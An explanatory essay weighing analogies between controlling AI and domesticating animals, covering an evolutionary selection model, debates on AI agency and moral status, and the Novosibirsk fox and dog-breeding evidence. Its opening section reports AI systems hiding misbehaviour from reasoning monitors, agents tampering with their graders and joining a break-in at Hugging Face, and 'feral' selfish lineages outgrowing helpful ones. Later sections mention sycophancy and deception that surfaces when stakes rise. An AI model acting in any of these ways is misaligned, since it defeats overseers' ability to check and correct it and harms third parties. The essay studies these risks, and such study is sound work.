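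The upper limit therefore comes from the judges' mistakes. If the judges made none, compliant instances would grow at 0.90 whatever the penalty, and pretenders could never overtake them. If pretending took less effort than helping, no penalty would favour real help. In this model, people gain more from judging accurately and making pretence difficult than from increasing the penalty.

Lo and Zhao cite two cases of similar behaviour in AI systems. In 2025, Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Baker's experiment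 is closer to Lo and Zhao's model because it involved a penalty, but it changed the AI models through training rather than through competition between lineages over generations. The OpenAI case shows agents working against their graders, but it doesn't show that harsher penalties caused this.

Good behaviour that people select for may also fade once they stop selecting for it. Suppose that human control ends, people support helpful and selfish lineages alike, and failures are rare. If being fully helpful reduces a lineage's growth by 5% per AI generation, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, the helpful lineage would shrink over that time to about 8% of its former size relative to a selfish one. This is a version of the feral AI that Boudry and Friederich warn about, and it could happen without any system deciding to rebel.

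Nobody has measured the costs that these results depend on, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The four types are also fixed, whereas a developer who catches an AI system pretending can retrain it. On the other hand, the AI systems in the model don't reason about how people select them. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that more capable systems might foresee what their judges will reward and deliberately adjust their behaviour, or influence the institutions that judge them.

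## The case that the comparison does not carry over to AI

Some writers think AI is too unlike a horse or a dog for the history of working animals to be reassuring or alarming. They disagree about what the difference is. The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks AI is the first technology that acts for itself, while others think it doesn't act for itself, or that its intelligence is of a different kind from any animal's. A more general objection is that people can always find an animal to support what they already believe about AI.

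### The first technology to make decisions

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Nathan Gardels about his book *Nexus* (2024), Harari argued that every earlier technology was a tool in human hands. People still had to decide what to print with the printing press and which cities to bomb with the atom bomb, but he said AI is starting to make such choices itself. He repeated the argument at Davos in January 2026, comparing AI to a knife that decides for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

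A guard dog fits this description quite well. While its owner sleeps, the dog decides whether the person climbing over the fence is a burglar or the neighbour's son. The horse that brought its unconscious driver down the mountain also made decisions. If animals count as technology, as Edmund Russell and other historians have argued, then some technologies were making decisions thousands of years before AI.

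Harari could reply that people invented AI, whereas they only found animals and modified them. Wolves could chase and bite long before anyone bred them. But breeders have changed some animals a great deal, and AI developers also start with something they found, since a language model gets much of its ability from text that people wrote for other purposes. The danger that worries Harari also has little to do with whether people invented the agent. At Davos he illustrated it with a story, which he called part myth and part history, about Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed how weak their employers were, and took the country.

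A better defence is that animals don't produce ideas. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest essay for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, Harari writes that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but couldn't write a new commentary on it, whereas AI can. The owner of a guard dog doesn't know whom it will bite, but does know roughly what the worst outcome would be. Listing in advance what could go wrong is much harder with an agent that can devise new weapons or financial products. Harari's claim is therefore reasonable if he narrows it to say that AI is the first technology that both makes decisions and produces new ideas.

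But his main example of harm that AI has already done doesn't depend on new ideas. He told Gardels that social media companies gave their algorithms the goal of keeping people on the site, and that the algorithms discovered that hatred, fear and greed did this best. The companies hadn't intended this. The algorithms mostly chose among posts that people had written, so they were making decisions without inventing much. No animal could write a commentary on the Bible, but animal trainers also deal with agents that find unwelcome ways to earn a reward, so their experience may be relevant to this kind of failure.

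### Whether AI is an agent at all

Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, rejects Harari's claim for the opposite reason. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) describes three ways of thinking about AI, as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool, and defends the last. In her account, an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself. She argues that machines can't currently do these things, and that people who talk as if they could are transferring agency to machines, or really to whoever designs and controls them. She also rejects "collaborator", citing critics who say collaboration requires partners with a similar capacity for intentional action or moral responsibility.

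If AI is only a tool, the comparison with animals fails, because a tool has no goals of its own for a trainer to work with. But Margaryan's definition of an agent is so demanding that it would probably exclude most working animals too. A milk horse doesn't examine its motives, and a sheepdog has no moral responsibility comparable to the shepherd's. Yet a horse can bolt, so its driver can't safely treat it as a mere tool. For the purpose of control, it matters more whether something pursues goals and adjusts its actions to circumstances, as both a horse and an AI system that repairs software do.

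Margaryan's moral reason for preferring the word "tool" is that people should choose the goals and stay in control. That is a sensible aim, but it doesn't require AI to lack agency, since dog owners also try to stay in control of animals that make choices. Her factual claim that machines can't act with forethought has become harder to defend. The OpenAI agents that took part in breaking into Hugging Face in 2026 may have had no intentions in her sense, but the break-in was a problem for Hugging Face whether or not they did.

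Harari and Margaryan disagree partly about words. He contrasts AI with passive tools such as knives and printing presses, and she contrasts it with people. Neither considers working animals, which people owned and used as tools even though the animals made decisions.

### Machines that don't suffer

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, accept that robots and animals have several things in common. ViSmedia's *Robots Should not be Treated Like Animals*, a summary from the University of Bergen, lists some of these similarities: people can train both and become attached to both, and both can help or harm people. But Johnson and Verdicchio think the comparison is misleading about whether robots have moral status, who is liable for the damage they do, and whether cruelty to them makes people crueller to each other.

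Johnson and Verdicchio argue that animals have moral status because they can suffer, and that robots can't suffer. Engineers may one day build a robot with internal states they call suffering, but Johnson and Verdicchio think the word would be a metaphor. They conclude that the moral status of animals is no reason to grant it to robots.

The philosopher John Danaher replied in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, that this is mostly an assertion. Nobody can observe another creature's feelings directly, so he thinks behaviour is the best evidence of them, for a robot as much as for a dog. If a robot consistently behaved as if it could suffer, he argues, people should treat it as though it could. Language models have made this test harder to apply because they have learned from countless human descriptions of feelings, whereas a dog doesn't learn to yelp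 by reading about pain. Harari said at Davos that AI can describe love better than any poet, although there is no evidence that it feels anything.

Whether an animal or AI system can suffer also affects how much control people can have over it. Danaher recalls an experiment by the neuroscientist José Delgado, who implanted electrodes in a bull's brain and used a radio controller to stop it from charging at him. Owners of dangerous animals could use similar devices, but Danaher suspects they don't mainly because people would consider it cruel. If AI systems can't suffer, developers may be free to change their motives directly or shut them down at any moment. The animal record would then be too pessimistic a guide, because it comes from people who had cruder methods and, at least sometimes, scruples about using them. If AI systems can suffer, these controls would raise some of the same moral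 questions.

Johnson and Verdicchio agree that owners or makers should pay for the damage robots do, but they don't base this on the comparison with animals. A robot's makers create it entirely, while an animal's owner only trains a creature that already exists. Johnson and Verdicchio write that people completely understand a robot's circuits and that human coders wrote its instructions. They stress that even machines that learn depend on people to set them up and train them.

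Today's agents undermine part of this argument, because nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026), an article on the law of damages, describes such a network as a black box containing billions or trillions of inscrutable numbers. Its makers can look up any of these numbers and still not know how the system will behave in an unfamiliar situation. To find out, they mostly have to try it and watch, as an animal trainer does.

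Danaher had already questioned the claim of complete knowledge in 2019. He pointed out that teams build robots from existing hardware and software, and that some of this software is opaque to humans. He also doubted that knowing how something works makes a person responsible for it. Biologists have mapped the neural circuitry of a small worm, *C. elegans*, but nobody blames them for what the worms do. He considered the contrast between natural animals and artificial machines a red herring, partly because people have long bred domestic animals.

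Johnson and Verdicchio are still right that makers have more influence over a robot than most owners have over an animal. Someone who buys a puppy didn't choose its ancestors, but an AI company often decides what its model learns from, which behaviour to reward and when to release it. The company resembles a breeder, trainer and owner combined, which is a reason to expect more of it than of a dog owner, even if it understands its model no better than the owner understands the dog.

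Darling worries that people who are cruel to robots might become more cruel to other people, though she doesn't think their cruelty can harm the robots. Johnson and Verdicchio doubt that violence towards animals has this effect, since many farmers and slaughterhouse workers don't become violent towards people. Designers could make robots look less human and show no signs of pain, whereas nobody can redesign an animal so that it doesn't suffer. Danaher agrees that the comparison adds little here, because only evidence about people and robots can show how one affects the other.

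### A chimpanzee or a golden retriever

In *Against most AI risk analogies*, Matthew Barnett (2024) wants people to apply this standard much more widely. He cites Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, who compared developing AI to raising a baby chimpanzee. The chimpanzee may be charming when it is young, but as an adult it could tear off its owner's face, however well the owner has treated it. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. People raise both at home, but the two animals suggest opposite conclusions about whether AI will be safe.

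Barnett accepts that the chimpanzee comparison shows a good upbringing could fail. He objects that people also take it as a sign that failure is likely, although nothing in the comparison supports this. He objects in the same way to the comparison with human evolution, since an optimist could just as well compare AI training with the way a person learns over a lifetime. He thinks people often choose whichever comparison fits their conclusion, which then makes it seem that they have a detailed model of how AI works.

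One reply is that golden retrievers are the less representative choice, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of all species. But the success rate depends on which animals one counts. It is very low among all species, higher among species that people seriously tried to domesticate, and probably higher still among populations that people bred for docility over many generations. Choosing between these groups requires knowing which of them AI most resembles, which was the original question.

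Barnett himself finds the chimpanzee comparison misleading because nobody has bred chimpanzees for good behaviour, and others reject Hinton's tiger cub for the same reason. This is a good point, but it also shows that some comparisons are less arbitrary than others, because only some similarities affect the outcome. If dogs are safe because they were selected for good behaviour, AI's similarity to dogs in this respect matters more than their physical differences. But then the argument depends on whether such selection works in AI systems, which people can investigate without comparing AI to dogs.

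Barnett advises replacing analogies with specific arguments about AI, which is difficult when the systems don't exist yet. He forecasts that developers will keep shaping AI to fill human roles, that progress will be gradual and that regulation will increase, and he calls this a straightforward extrapolation of trends in 2024. Critics replied that such a forecast also depends on judging which past developments the future will resemble. They also defended analogies that make a limited point. Someone who mentions the mountain horse to show that an agent can finish a job while its supervisor is unconscious doesn't need to show that AI is like a horse in any other way.

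### Animals and ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, has a more specific reason to avoid comparisons with animals. His *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) responds to an interview with Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who wants to build machines that learn from experience as animals do and who thinks that understanding a squirrel would get researchers most of the way. Karpathy points out that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. Evolution had already prepared its brain to do this, since it can't have learned to run so quickly by twitching its muscles at random and repeating whatever worked.

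Developers can't rerun evolution, so a language model gets its start from training on human text instead. Karpathy calls this "our crappy evolution". He describes the results as ghosts, because they are imperfect replicas made from the documents people have left behind. In *The space of minds*, he lists the pressures that shape each kind of intelligence, and some of the differences affect how people might control it:

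| | Animals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Inborn abilities and drives from evolution | Patterns in human text |
| What success depends on | Survival, reproduction and getting along with others | Imitating text, completing tasks and pleasing users |
| Cost of failing at a task | Possibly death, so animals need to be competent at many things | Usually much less, so abilities can be very uneven |
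| Learning | Continues throughout life, in one body | Largely stops before release, and each session starts from the same fixed numbers |

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel questioned whether training on text resembles evolution. Human DNA holds about three gigabytes of information, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so he suggested that evolution supplies a way of learning, whereas training on text supplies knowledge. Karpathy conceded that the distinction was subtle, but thought that training on text supplies both. The model learns facts and also develops general abilities, such as learning from examples that a user gives it.

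If Karpathy is right, people should be careful with any argument that depends on inherited drives. Language models have no wild ancestors, so breeders' success in reducing fear and aggression in dogs is weak evidence about AI. The same applies to warnings based on elephants that panic. A model could still have dangerous motives, because human writing is full of people who lie, seek power or refuse to die, and a system that imitates people can imitate this behavior too.

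Karpathy's contrast is a weaker objection to comparisons with animal training. Developers also reward language models for completing tasks, and he thinks this gives the models an urge to guess the task in order to collect the reward. Users' approval makes them sycophantic. Both tendencies come from a process much like operant training. Karpathy also thinks that further training might make language models more like animals, or that the two might diverge for good, and he suggests that the models could be to animals as planes are to birds.

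### What an analogy can establish

The example of planes and birds is useful because people know how it turned out. Birds proved that something heavier than air could fly. Similarly, a dog that follows household rules without understanding them proves that good behaviour doesn't always require moral understanding, and a war elephant that tramples its own side proves that training doesn't guarantee obedience. One case is enough to refute a general claim about all agents, whether or not AI resembles dogs or elephants in other ways.

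The shape of birds' wings also gave engineers a clue to how an aircraft might produce lift, but they still had to test the wings they built. Similarly, the breathing trouble of pugs suggests that selecting strongly for one trait can make another worse. The physical cause, a shortened skull, doesn't carry over to neural networks. But researchers can test the general idea, for example by training a model to be more agreeable and measuring whether it becomes less truthful. If it does, that result is evidence about AI, while the comparison with pugs is only a reason to run the experiment.

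An analogy with working animals can't supply the probability that an AI agent will fail. Even if an ancient army had kept perfect records showing that one elephant in twenty turned on its own side in each battle, that rate would depend on the animals' wounds, the noise and the skill of their handlers. It wouldn't show how often an AI agent will exceed its instructions. Estimating that requires counting failures among AI agents doing similar work with similar safeguards, and counting again when the agents or the work change.

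## Whether breeding for docility gives reliable docility

People who find dog breeding reassuring assume that breeders can produce a gentle temper on purpose. Nobody kept records when people first bred dogs or horses, so the clearest evidence comes from modern breeding programmes. In the best known, geneticists in Siberia bred foxes that whimper for attention and lick people's hands. Popular accounts usually leave out that these foxes came from stock that was already tamer than wild foxes when the programme began.

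### How selection shifts a population

Geneticists predict the effect of selective breeding with the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

S is how far the animals chosen for breeding score above their generation's average. R, the response, is how far the next generation's average rises. The heritability, h², is the share of the differences between animals that comes from genes whose effects parents pass on, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If it were 0, the calmest animals would be calm only because of upbringing and chance, and breeding from them would not make the next generation calmer.

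Suppose a breeder scores foxes for tameness and the scores form a bell curve, averaging 50, with about two thirds of the foxes between 40 and 60. The tamest 5% of males average about 70.6 and the tamest 20% of females about 64. If only these animals breed, the parents' average is 67.3 and S is 17.3. With a heritability of 0.35, R = 0.35 × 17.3, or about 6.1, so the next generation averages about 56. The scores are invented, but the heritability and the shares that breed are close to those in the Siberian experiment.

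Ten such generations would bring the average above 110, far beyond anything the breeder is likely to have seen at the start. This wouldn't require new mutations, because each founder carries some gene variants that favour tameness, and selection gradually brings them together in the same animals. In practice progress slows, because once every fox carries a variant, selection can't make it more common.

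The equation predicts only an average. A breeder can't use it to predict how dangerous the worst animal in the next generation will be, or how the calmer animals will behave in situations where nobody scored their parents.

### The Novosibirsk foxes

The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started the fox experiment in Novosibirsk in 1959. Many kinds of domestic animal have floppy ears, curly tails or patchy coats, and Belyaev suspected these traits were by-products of selection for tameness. He tested the idea by breeding foxes for tameness and nothing else. Lyudmila Trut, who led the research after his death, described its first 40 years in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

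Belyaev began with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. His team didn't train the foxes, because it wanted any change in their temper to be genetic. Most of them lived in cages and met people only briefly. When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The experimenter did this once in a cage and once in an enclosure, where the pup could go to another pup instead. The team repeated the test every month until the pup was six or seven months old, and soon afterwards put it in one of these classes:

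| Class | Behaviour towards the experimenter |
|---|---|
| III | Flees, or bites when stroked or handled |
| II | Accepts petting and handling but shows no friendliness |
| I | Wags its tail and whines |
| IE, the "domesticated elite" | Seeks contact, whimpers for attention, sniffs and licks |

The team had to add the elite class in the sixth generation because some foxes had become friendlier than the original scale allowed for. Selection was strict, and in the years before Trut's article the team typically let no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed.

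In Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, a leader of the experiment recalls that elite foxes made up 2% of the sixth generation. Trut puts the elite share at 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70 to 80% of the population by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations. According to the University of Illinois' *History of The Fox Domestication Project*, the foxes reached the point in 1985 where little variation in behaviour remained.

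To separate the effects of genes and upbringing, the team gave newborn pups to foster mothers and transplanted embryos between females that reacted differently to people. It concluded that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes responded to an experimenter. Pups from the tame line first showed fear of unfamiliar things at nine weeks or later, compared with six weeks for ordinary fox pups, which gave them longer to get used to people. After 12 generations, the tame foxes' resting level of certain stress hormones was slightly more than half that of a comparison group, and by the 28th to 30th generation it had halved again.

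The institute also bred foxes for aggression. It began this line in 1970 to preserve the behaviour for research, because fur farms usually get rid of very aggressive animals. Johnson, Wittgenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, explain that the breeders chose parents by how far away a person was when the fox turned hostile, and by how intensely it reacted. After more than 40 generations of separate breeding, one line sought people out and the other was aggressive and hard to handle. Both lines lived on a farm, so farm life can't explain the difference.

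Johnson and colleagues also compared the DNA of 20 foxes from each line. Of about 48,000 genetic markers, 68 differed significantly in frequency between the lines. Some of these probably lie near genes that affect temperament, but nobody has found a single gene for docility that a breeder could check.

The experiment is strong evidence that selection can change temperament a great deal. Trut reports that the aggression of the herd's wild ancestors disappeared entirely, and that even Class III foxes were tamer than the calmest ordinary farm foxes. But the team selected for friendliness towards people, and the foxes did not become gentle in general. Pups sharing an enclosure snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler's attention. The tests also involved a calm person offering food, so they are little evidence of how a fox would react to pain or to a threatening stranger.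 Trut and others did raise a few of the foxes as pets or in the laboratory, and found them good-tempered and devoted, though as independent as cats.

### A head start in Canada

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the experiment's foxes back to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes in captivity since the 1880s. The experiment therefore didn't start with wild foxes, though people often describe it as turning wild animals into something like dogs within ten generations.

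Fur traders had tried to breed captive foxes before and failed. Most of the foxes wouldn't mate, and females often ate their young. Robert Oulton persuaded his partner, Charles Dalton, to give the foxes large enclosures with hollow logs as dens. They had their first breeding pair by 1883 and started a farm four years later. The two men selected foxes partly for their fur. Lord and colleagues found no report of anyone deliberately breeding foxes to be friendly, but experts at the time noticed that docile foxes produced more young, so captivity probably favoured docility anyway. A photograph from 1922 shows a fur promoter, Leo Frank, holding a fox. In 1928 Frank supplied 65 pairs to start fur farming in Russia.

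Belyaev's experiment therefore began after some seventy years of farm breeding, and he chose unusually calm foxes even from that stock. Genetic evidence supports the Canadian origin. In *Missing history of a modern domesticate* (2024), Rando, Alexander and colleagues examined maternally inherited DNA from 369 foxes in ten farm populations. All 15 maternal lineages came from North America, and most were consistent with an origin in eastern Canada.

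Trut had never hidden the farm origin, and wrote in 1999 that the founders were already tamer than wild foxes. Johnson and colleagues, who include Trut, also think that selection acted on genetic variation already present in the founders. They disagree with Lord and colleagues mostly about what the speed of the change means. Lord and colleagues compare the experiment to breeding working dogs from parents that already show the wanted behaviour. In one study, breeding from nervous parents changed dogs' behaviour within three generations.

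The institute had much more trouble when it started with wild animals. Trut reports that only eight of 50 wild-caught river otters contributed offspring to the next generation. Among wild-caught grey rats, 14% had young that lived to adulthood. The institute gave up on the otters, according to Lord and colleagues. A breeder can select for docility only among animals that survive and reproduce in captivity, and getting a new species to do so may be the hardest step.

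### Traits that came along with tameness

Belyaev thought that selecting for tameness had also changed the foxes' appearance. The team first noticed unusual coat colours in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and curled tails. After 15 to 20 generations, some foxes had underbites, overbites or shorter legs. Biologists call these traits together the domestication syndrome, although they disagree about which traits belong to it. When Lord and colleagues compared ten publications on the subject, no trait appeared in all ten lists.

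Belyaev's explanation was that the genes controlling an animal's hormones and nervous system also help to time its development. Selection for tameness could therefore disturb that timing and change a fox's coat and skull along with its temper. Trut describes one likely case, in foxes with a variant called Star. The cells that will colour the fur reach certain parts of the embryo about two days late, and some may die as a result, which leaves white patches.

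Lord and colleagues object that most of these traits were present in Canada before the experiment began. They also assembled figures on how common each one became:

| Trait | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected foxes | Already seen on Canadian farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

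Two of the differences look large, but the sources don't report whether the differences are statistically significant, and chance could have produced them. The foxes had passed through three bottlenecks, when a few animals founded the Canadian farms, then the Russian industry, and then the experiment. In a population with so few ancestors, a genetic variant can become common by chance, even if it gives no advantage. Trut had ruled out inbreeding as the cause because matings between close relatives were rare, but variants can still spread by chance without such matings.

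A curled tail may be a sign of excitement at seeing people rather than a separate trait, since foxes raise their tails when excited. The selected foxes also had a longer breeding season, which could follow directly from their lower stress, since stress is known to limit reproduction in captivity.

Some biologists think this criticism goes too far. According to Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, Zeder (2020) argued in *Straw Foxes* that if the founding foxes already had traits of the domestication syndrome, that hardly shows the syndrome doesn't exist. The argument has some force, since life on the Canadian farms may have selected for tameness before Belyaev did. It is weaker for white patches, because Canadian breeders deliberately chose foxes with unusual markings.

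Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accept several of the points about the foxes' origins but still argue that there is a small core of shared traits. They think Lord and colleagues used too strict a test. It required a trait to become common when selection for tameness began, to be more frequent in selected animals, and to go with greater tameness in individuals. Yet they agree that there is little evidence for an explanation like Belyaev's, in which the same genes produce both tameness and the other traits.

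Gleeson and Wilson offer another explanation for the similar traits. When people control breeding, males no longer have to fight rivals or attract females, food and protection from predators become more reliable, and captivity puts stress on mothers. These changes affect many species in similar ways, so different species could develop similar traits even if those traits have no special genetic link to tameness.

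A breeder who wants only docility needs to know why other traits change along with it. If the same genes control both, the breeder may have to accept some unwanted changes. If the other changes came from chance or from other pressures in captivity, larger populations and better conditions might prevent them. Most of the available tests suggest that the traits aren't tightly linked. In rats selected for tameness, white spotting and low fear aren't inherited together. *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* reports that a dog's pigmentation doesn't predict its level of cortisol, a stress hormone.

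Some side effects were nevertheless real and harmful. When Canadian breeders mated two white-marked foxes, some of the offspring held their heads askew, and Belyaev later described the same problem in his own foxes. The Canadian breeders wanted the white fur, so the harm to their foxes came with selection for appearance. Like the breathing trouble of pugs, it is a reason for breeders to check the whole animal and not only the trait they want to improve.

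### What breeders changed in dogs

Dogs are better evidence than foxes about useful work, because people have asked them to do far more than accept being stroked. Herding is one example. A hunting wolf stares at its prey, stalks it, chases it, bites it and kills it. An account associated with the biologist Raymond Coppinger, one of Lord's co-authors, describes herding as a shortened version of this sequence. *Genome-Wide Association Studies Reveal Neurological Genes for Dog Herding, Predation, Temperament* similarly describes breeders strengthening the stare, the stalk and the chase, and suppressing the bite and the kill.

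The remaining drive makes the dog useful, but the dog doesn't inherit an understanding of what a farmer wants. A herding dog without proper training or enough work may try to herd other creatures, including people. Breeding produced a dog that likes to chase and seldom kills, but the shepherd still has to teach it which animals to move and where to take them.

Breeding in general seems to make a behaviour easier or harder to trigger more often than it removes the behaviour. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion from 2025, reviews comparisons between farm animals and their wild relatives. Domestic pigs are less watchful and more tolerant of strangers than wild ones, but they still have a strong urge to build nests. Researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, to fear humans less. The birds became calmer and explored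 less, but they wanted to perch and bathe in dust as much as before.

If this pattern holds for aggression, docility usually means that an animal needs more provocation to attack. That makes it safer, and safe enough for most owners. But an owner who has never seen their dog bite can't conclude that it is unable to bite or that nothing would provoke it to. *A new future for dog breeding* acknowledges that some dogs develop behaviour their owners find a problem.

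Breeders can improve such traits faster when heritability is higher, but estimates of heritability vary widely. *Genetic dissection of complex behaviour traits in German Shepherd dogs* reports values from 0 to 0.23 for 13 behavioural traits. With a heritability of 0.10, the selection in the earlier example would raise the average score by 1.7 points per generation instead of 6.1. *Holding back the genes*, a review of research on dog behaviour, gives higher values for guide dogs, 0.46 for fear and 0.44 for success in training, and reports that breeding programmes have raised success rates.

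These heritability figures for fear and trainability depend on the population and on how researchers measure the behaviour. If two people score the same dog differently, their disagreement adds non-genetic variation, which lowers the estimate. Better measurement can therefore speed up a breeding programme even with the same dogs.

Breed predicts an individual dog's behaviour less reliably than many owners think. MacLean and colleagues found in 2019 that genes account for a large share of the behavioural differences between breeds. In 2022, Morrill and colleagues found that breed explained only about 9% of the behavioural differences between individual dogs. Both findings can be true because border collies can differ from bulldogs on average, largely for genetic reasons, while individual collies vary so much that breed is a poor predictor of how any one of them will behave.

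*Natural Born Detourers* disputes a common reading of the 2022 result, that breeds hardly differ in inherited behaviour. It points to the practical knowledge of people who work with dogs and to its own experiment, in which ancestry was associated with how well some modern breeds learned from others how to get around an obstacle. *Breed differences in social cognition, inhibitory control, and spatial problem-solving ability* cites earlier research in which the genetic relatedness of breeds accounted for much of the variation in how well dogs understand human gestures and restrain their impulses. Breeds still differed in both abilities when researchers controlled for training. The paper's own comparison couldn't control for training, and 45% of its Malinois were police dogs. A family choosing a pet would still learn more from the dog's own behaviour than from its pedigree.

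### Horses and the species people never domesticated

The genetic evidence from horses is much older but more indirect. The two places in the genome that Anthony and colleagues discuss contain the genes ZFPM1, linked to temper, and GSDMC, linked to the back. A 2025 genetic study in Science found signs that selection had favoured variants of both in early horses. Researchers connect ZFPM1 with calmness because it affects behaviour in mice, but nobody can test the temper of a horse that died 5,000 years ago. The finding fits the idea that people preferred manageable horses, but it doesn't show how manageable the horses became, and modern horses still bolt when frightened.

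Dogs and horses are successes, so a fair estimate of what breeding can do should also include the failures. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large wild land mammals that eat plants or a mixed diet, of which people had domesticated 14. He argued that one serious obstacle is enough to rule out a species, such as growing too slowly, not breeding in captivity, panicking easily or having a vicious temper. Elephants fail partly because they take so long to grow up.

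Nobody knows how many of the other 134 species people seriously tried to breed, so 14 out of 148 can't be treated as a success rate of about 9%. People may have ignored some species because they already had cattle or horses for the same work. Explaining the failures also risks circular reasoning, since it is easy to find something wrong with an animal once one knows that nobody domesticated it. A fur trader in 1880 could have listed the fox among the animals that won't breed in captivity and cited many failed attempts. Foxes later did breed in captivity, helped by hollow logs and larger enclosures.

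The otter example suggests that some obstacles are nevertheless real, at least for a programme with limited time and money. Diamond's count is a good reason not to assume that what worked with dogs would work with any animal, but it doesn't show that most of the remaining species can't be domesticated.

### Brains and independence

Docile animals might also be less intelligent. Many biologists include a smaller brain among the effects of domestication. One explanation is that animals that people feed and protect don't have to find food or watch for predators as carefully as their wild relatives do.

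Wright and colleagues cited smaller brains as one of the changes that domestic animals share. Lord, Larson and Karlsson reply in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that many of the comparisons use the wrong animals. Researchers compared domestic sheep with a wild species that had split from the sheep's closest wild relative more than a million years earlier. They compared modern horses with Przewalski's horses, which Lord and colleagues consider feral descendants of the first domestic horses. The objection about horses depends on the horses at Botai having been domestic, which other archaeologists dispute.

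Giant dog breeds have small brains for their size, but average-sized dogs do not differ significantly from modern wolves. Breeders produced many of the giant breeds long after domestication, so their brains are weak evidence of its effects. Lord and colleagues accepted pigs as the one well-supported case in their earlier paper, but in the later reply they doubted even this comparison because domestic pigs and wild boar have interbred for so long. The Novosibirsk foxes showed no reduction in brain size. This is expected if an easier life causes the reduction, since the selected and unselected foxes lived in similar cages.

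A smaller brain wouldn't by itself show that an animal had become worse at solving problems. According to the 2025 scientific opinion on fur animals, domestic animals' mental abilities differ only marginally from those of their ancestors. In one common test, researchers give an animal a container of food it can't open. Wolves tend to keep trying, whereas dogs more often turn to look at a person. Some researchers see this as a loss of persistence or independence. Others think asking for help is a sensible strategy for an animal that lives with people.

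Both interpretations may be partly right. A dog that turns to its owner is easier to supervise but less useful when the owner is away. Trut reports that several tame foxes escaped from the farm for days and that all came back. She thought they probably couldn't have survived in the wild. Cage life may explain some of this, as they had never needed to hunt, but the example still shows that successful breeding can make an animal more dependent on its keepers. Whether that is a drawback depends on the job. A guide dog must sometimes disobey an order to walk into traffic, so its trainers can't want it to be completely dependent.

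### What this does for the breeding argument

Optimists about AI are right that people can change an agent's dispositions by selecting on behaviour, even without knowing how those dispositions arise. Omi, Udagawa and colleagues (2026) write in *Identification of SORCS1 as a candidate gene associated with canine behavioral traits* that the molecular causes of behavioural differences between working dogs remain poorly understood, yet guide-dog breeders improved their results. This supports Boudry and Friederich's argument that breeders succeeded for a long time without knowing about genes. The two lines of foxes also support their view that the outcome depends on who selects and for what, because similar farm stock produced both affectionate animals and ones dangerous to handle.

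Christiano expects that his hypothetical programme to breed friendly humans would produce friendliness across the whole range of present human behaviour. The fox evidence can't support that expectation, because the breeders scored foxes in only a few kinds of encounter. Unlike the breeders, AI developers may also have to worry that a system is faking friendliness.

The foxes' head start also weakens the optimistic argument. A breeder can make rapid progress with animals that already tolerate people, but we can infer little from this about how long it would take with animals that don't. A network trained on human writing can already imitate patient and helpful people, so in this respect it may be more like a Canadian farm fox than a wild otter. But it can also imitate cruelty and deceit. Breeders got an aggressive line from farm foxes too, which is a reason to expect that training could bring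 out cruelty and deceit in a network.

Pessimists lose some evidence as well. The white patches and curled tails were once the best experimental support for the idea that selecting for good behaviour unavoidably changes other traits. If most of those traits were already present, and chance or excitement explains their spread, the foxes no longer support such a strong claim. The foxes with tilted heads still show that harmful side effects sometimes happen, but not that a careful breeder can't detect or avoid them.

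The stronger argument for pessimists is that selection often leaves an unwanted drive in place and makes it harder to trigger. A herding dog still has much of the wolf's hunting behaviour, and a calm dog may still bite if it is in enough pain. Similarly, training could make an AI system less likely to deceive people in ordinary conversations but leave it willing to do so when the stakes are higher. Researchers could look for this by varying the stakes.

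Selective breeding can also raise the average docility of a population without making every animal reliable. Even after more than 30 generations of very strict selection, 20 to 30% of the Novosibirsk foxes weren't in the elite class. That is an excellent result for a breeder, who can keep the best animals and exclude the rest, but it would be a poor basis for trusting an untested fox. Guide-dog schools train and assess each dog before giving it to a blind person, rather than relying on pedigree alone, and they reject dogs that turn out to be too fearful for the work.

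## Whether training holds when conditions change

Even a calm dog has to be trained to guide a blind person or find a bomb, and it then has to work in places its trainer has never seen. Animal trainers have had some striking successes at this, but they have often found that good behaviour learned in training doesn't last in new conditions, for several reasons. Optimists about AI assume that it will last in AI systems.

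### How reward training works

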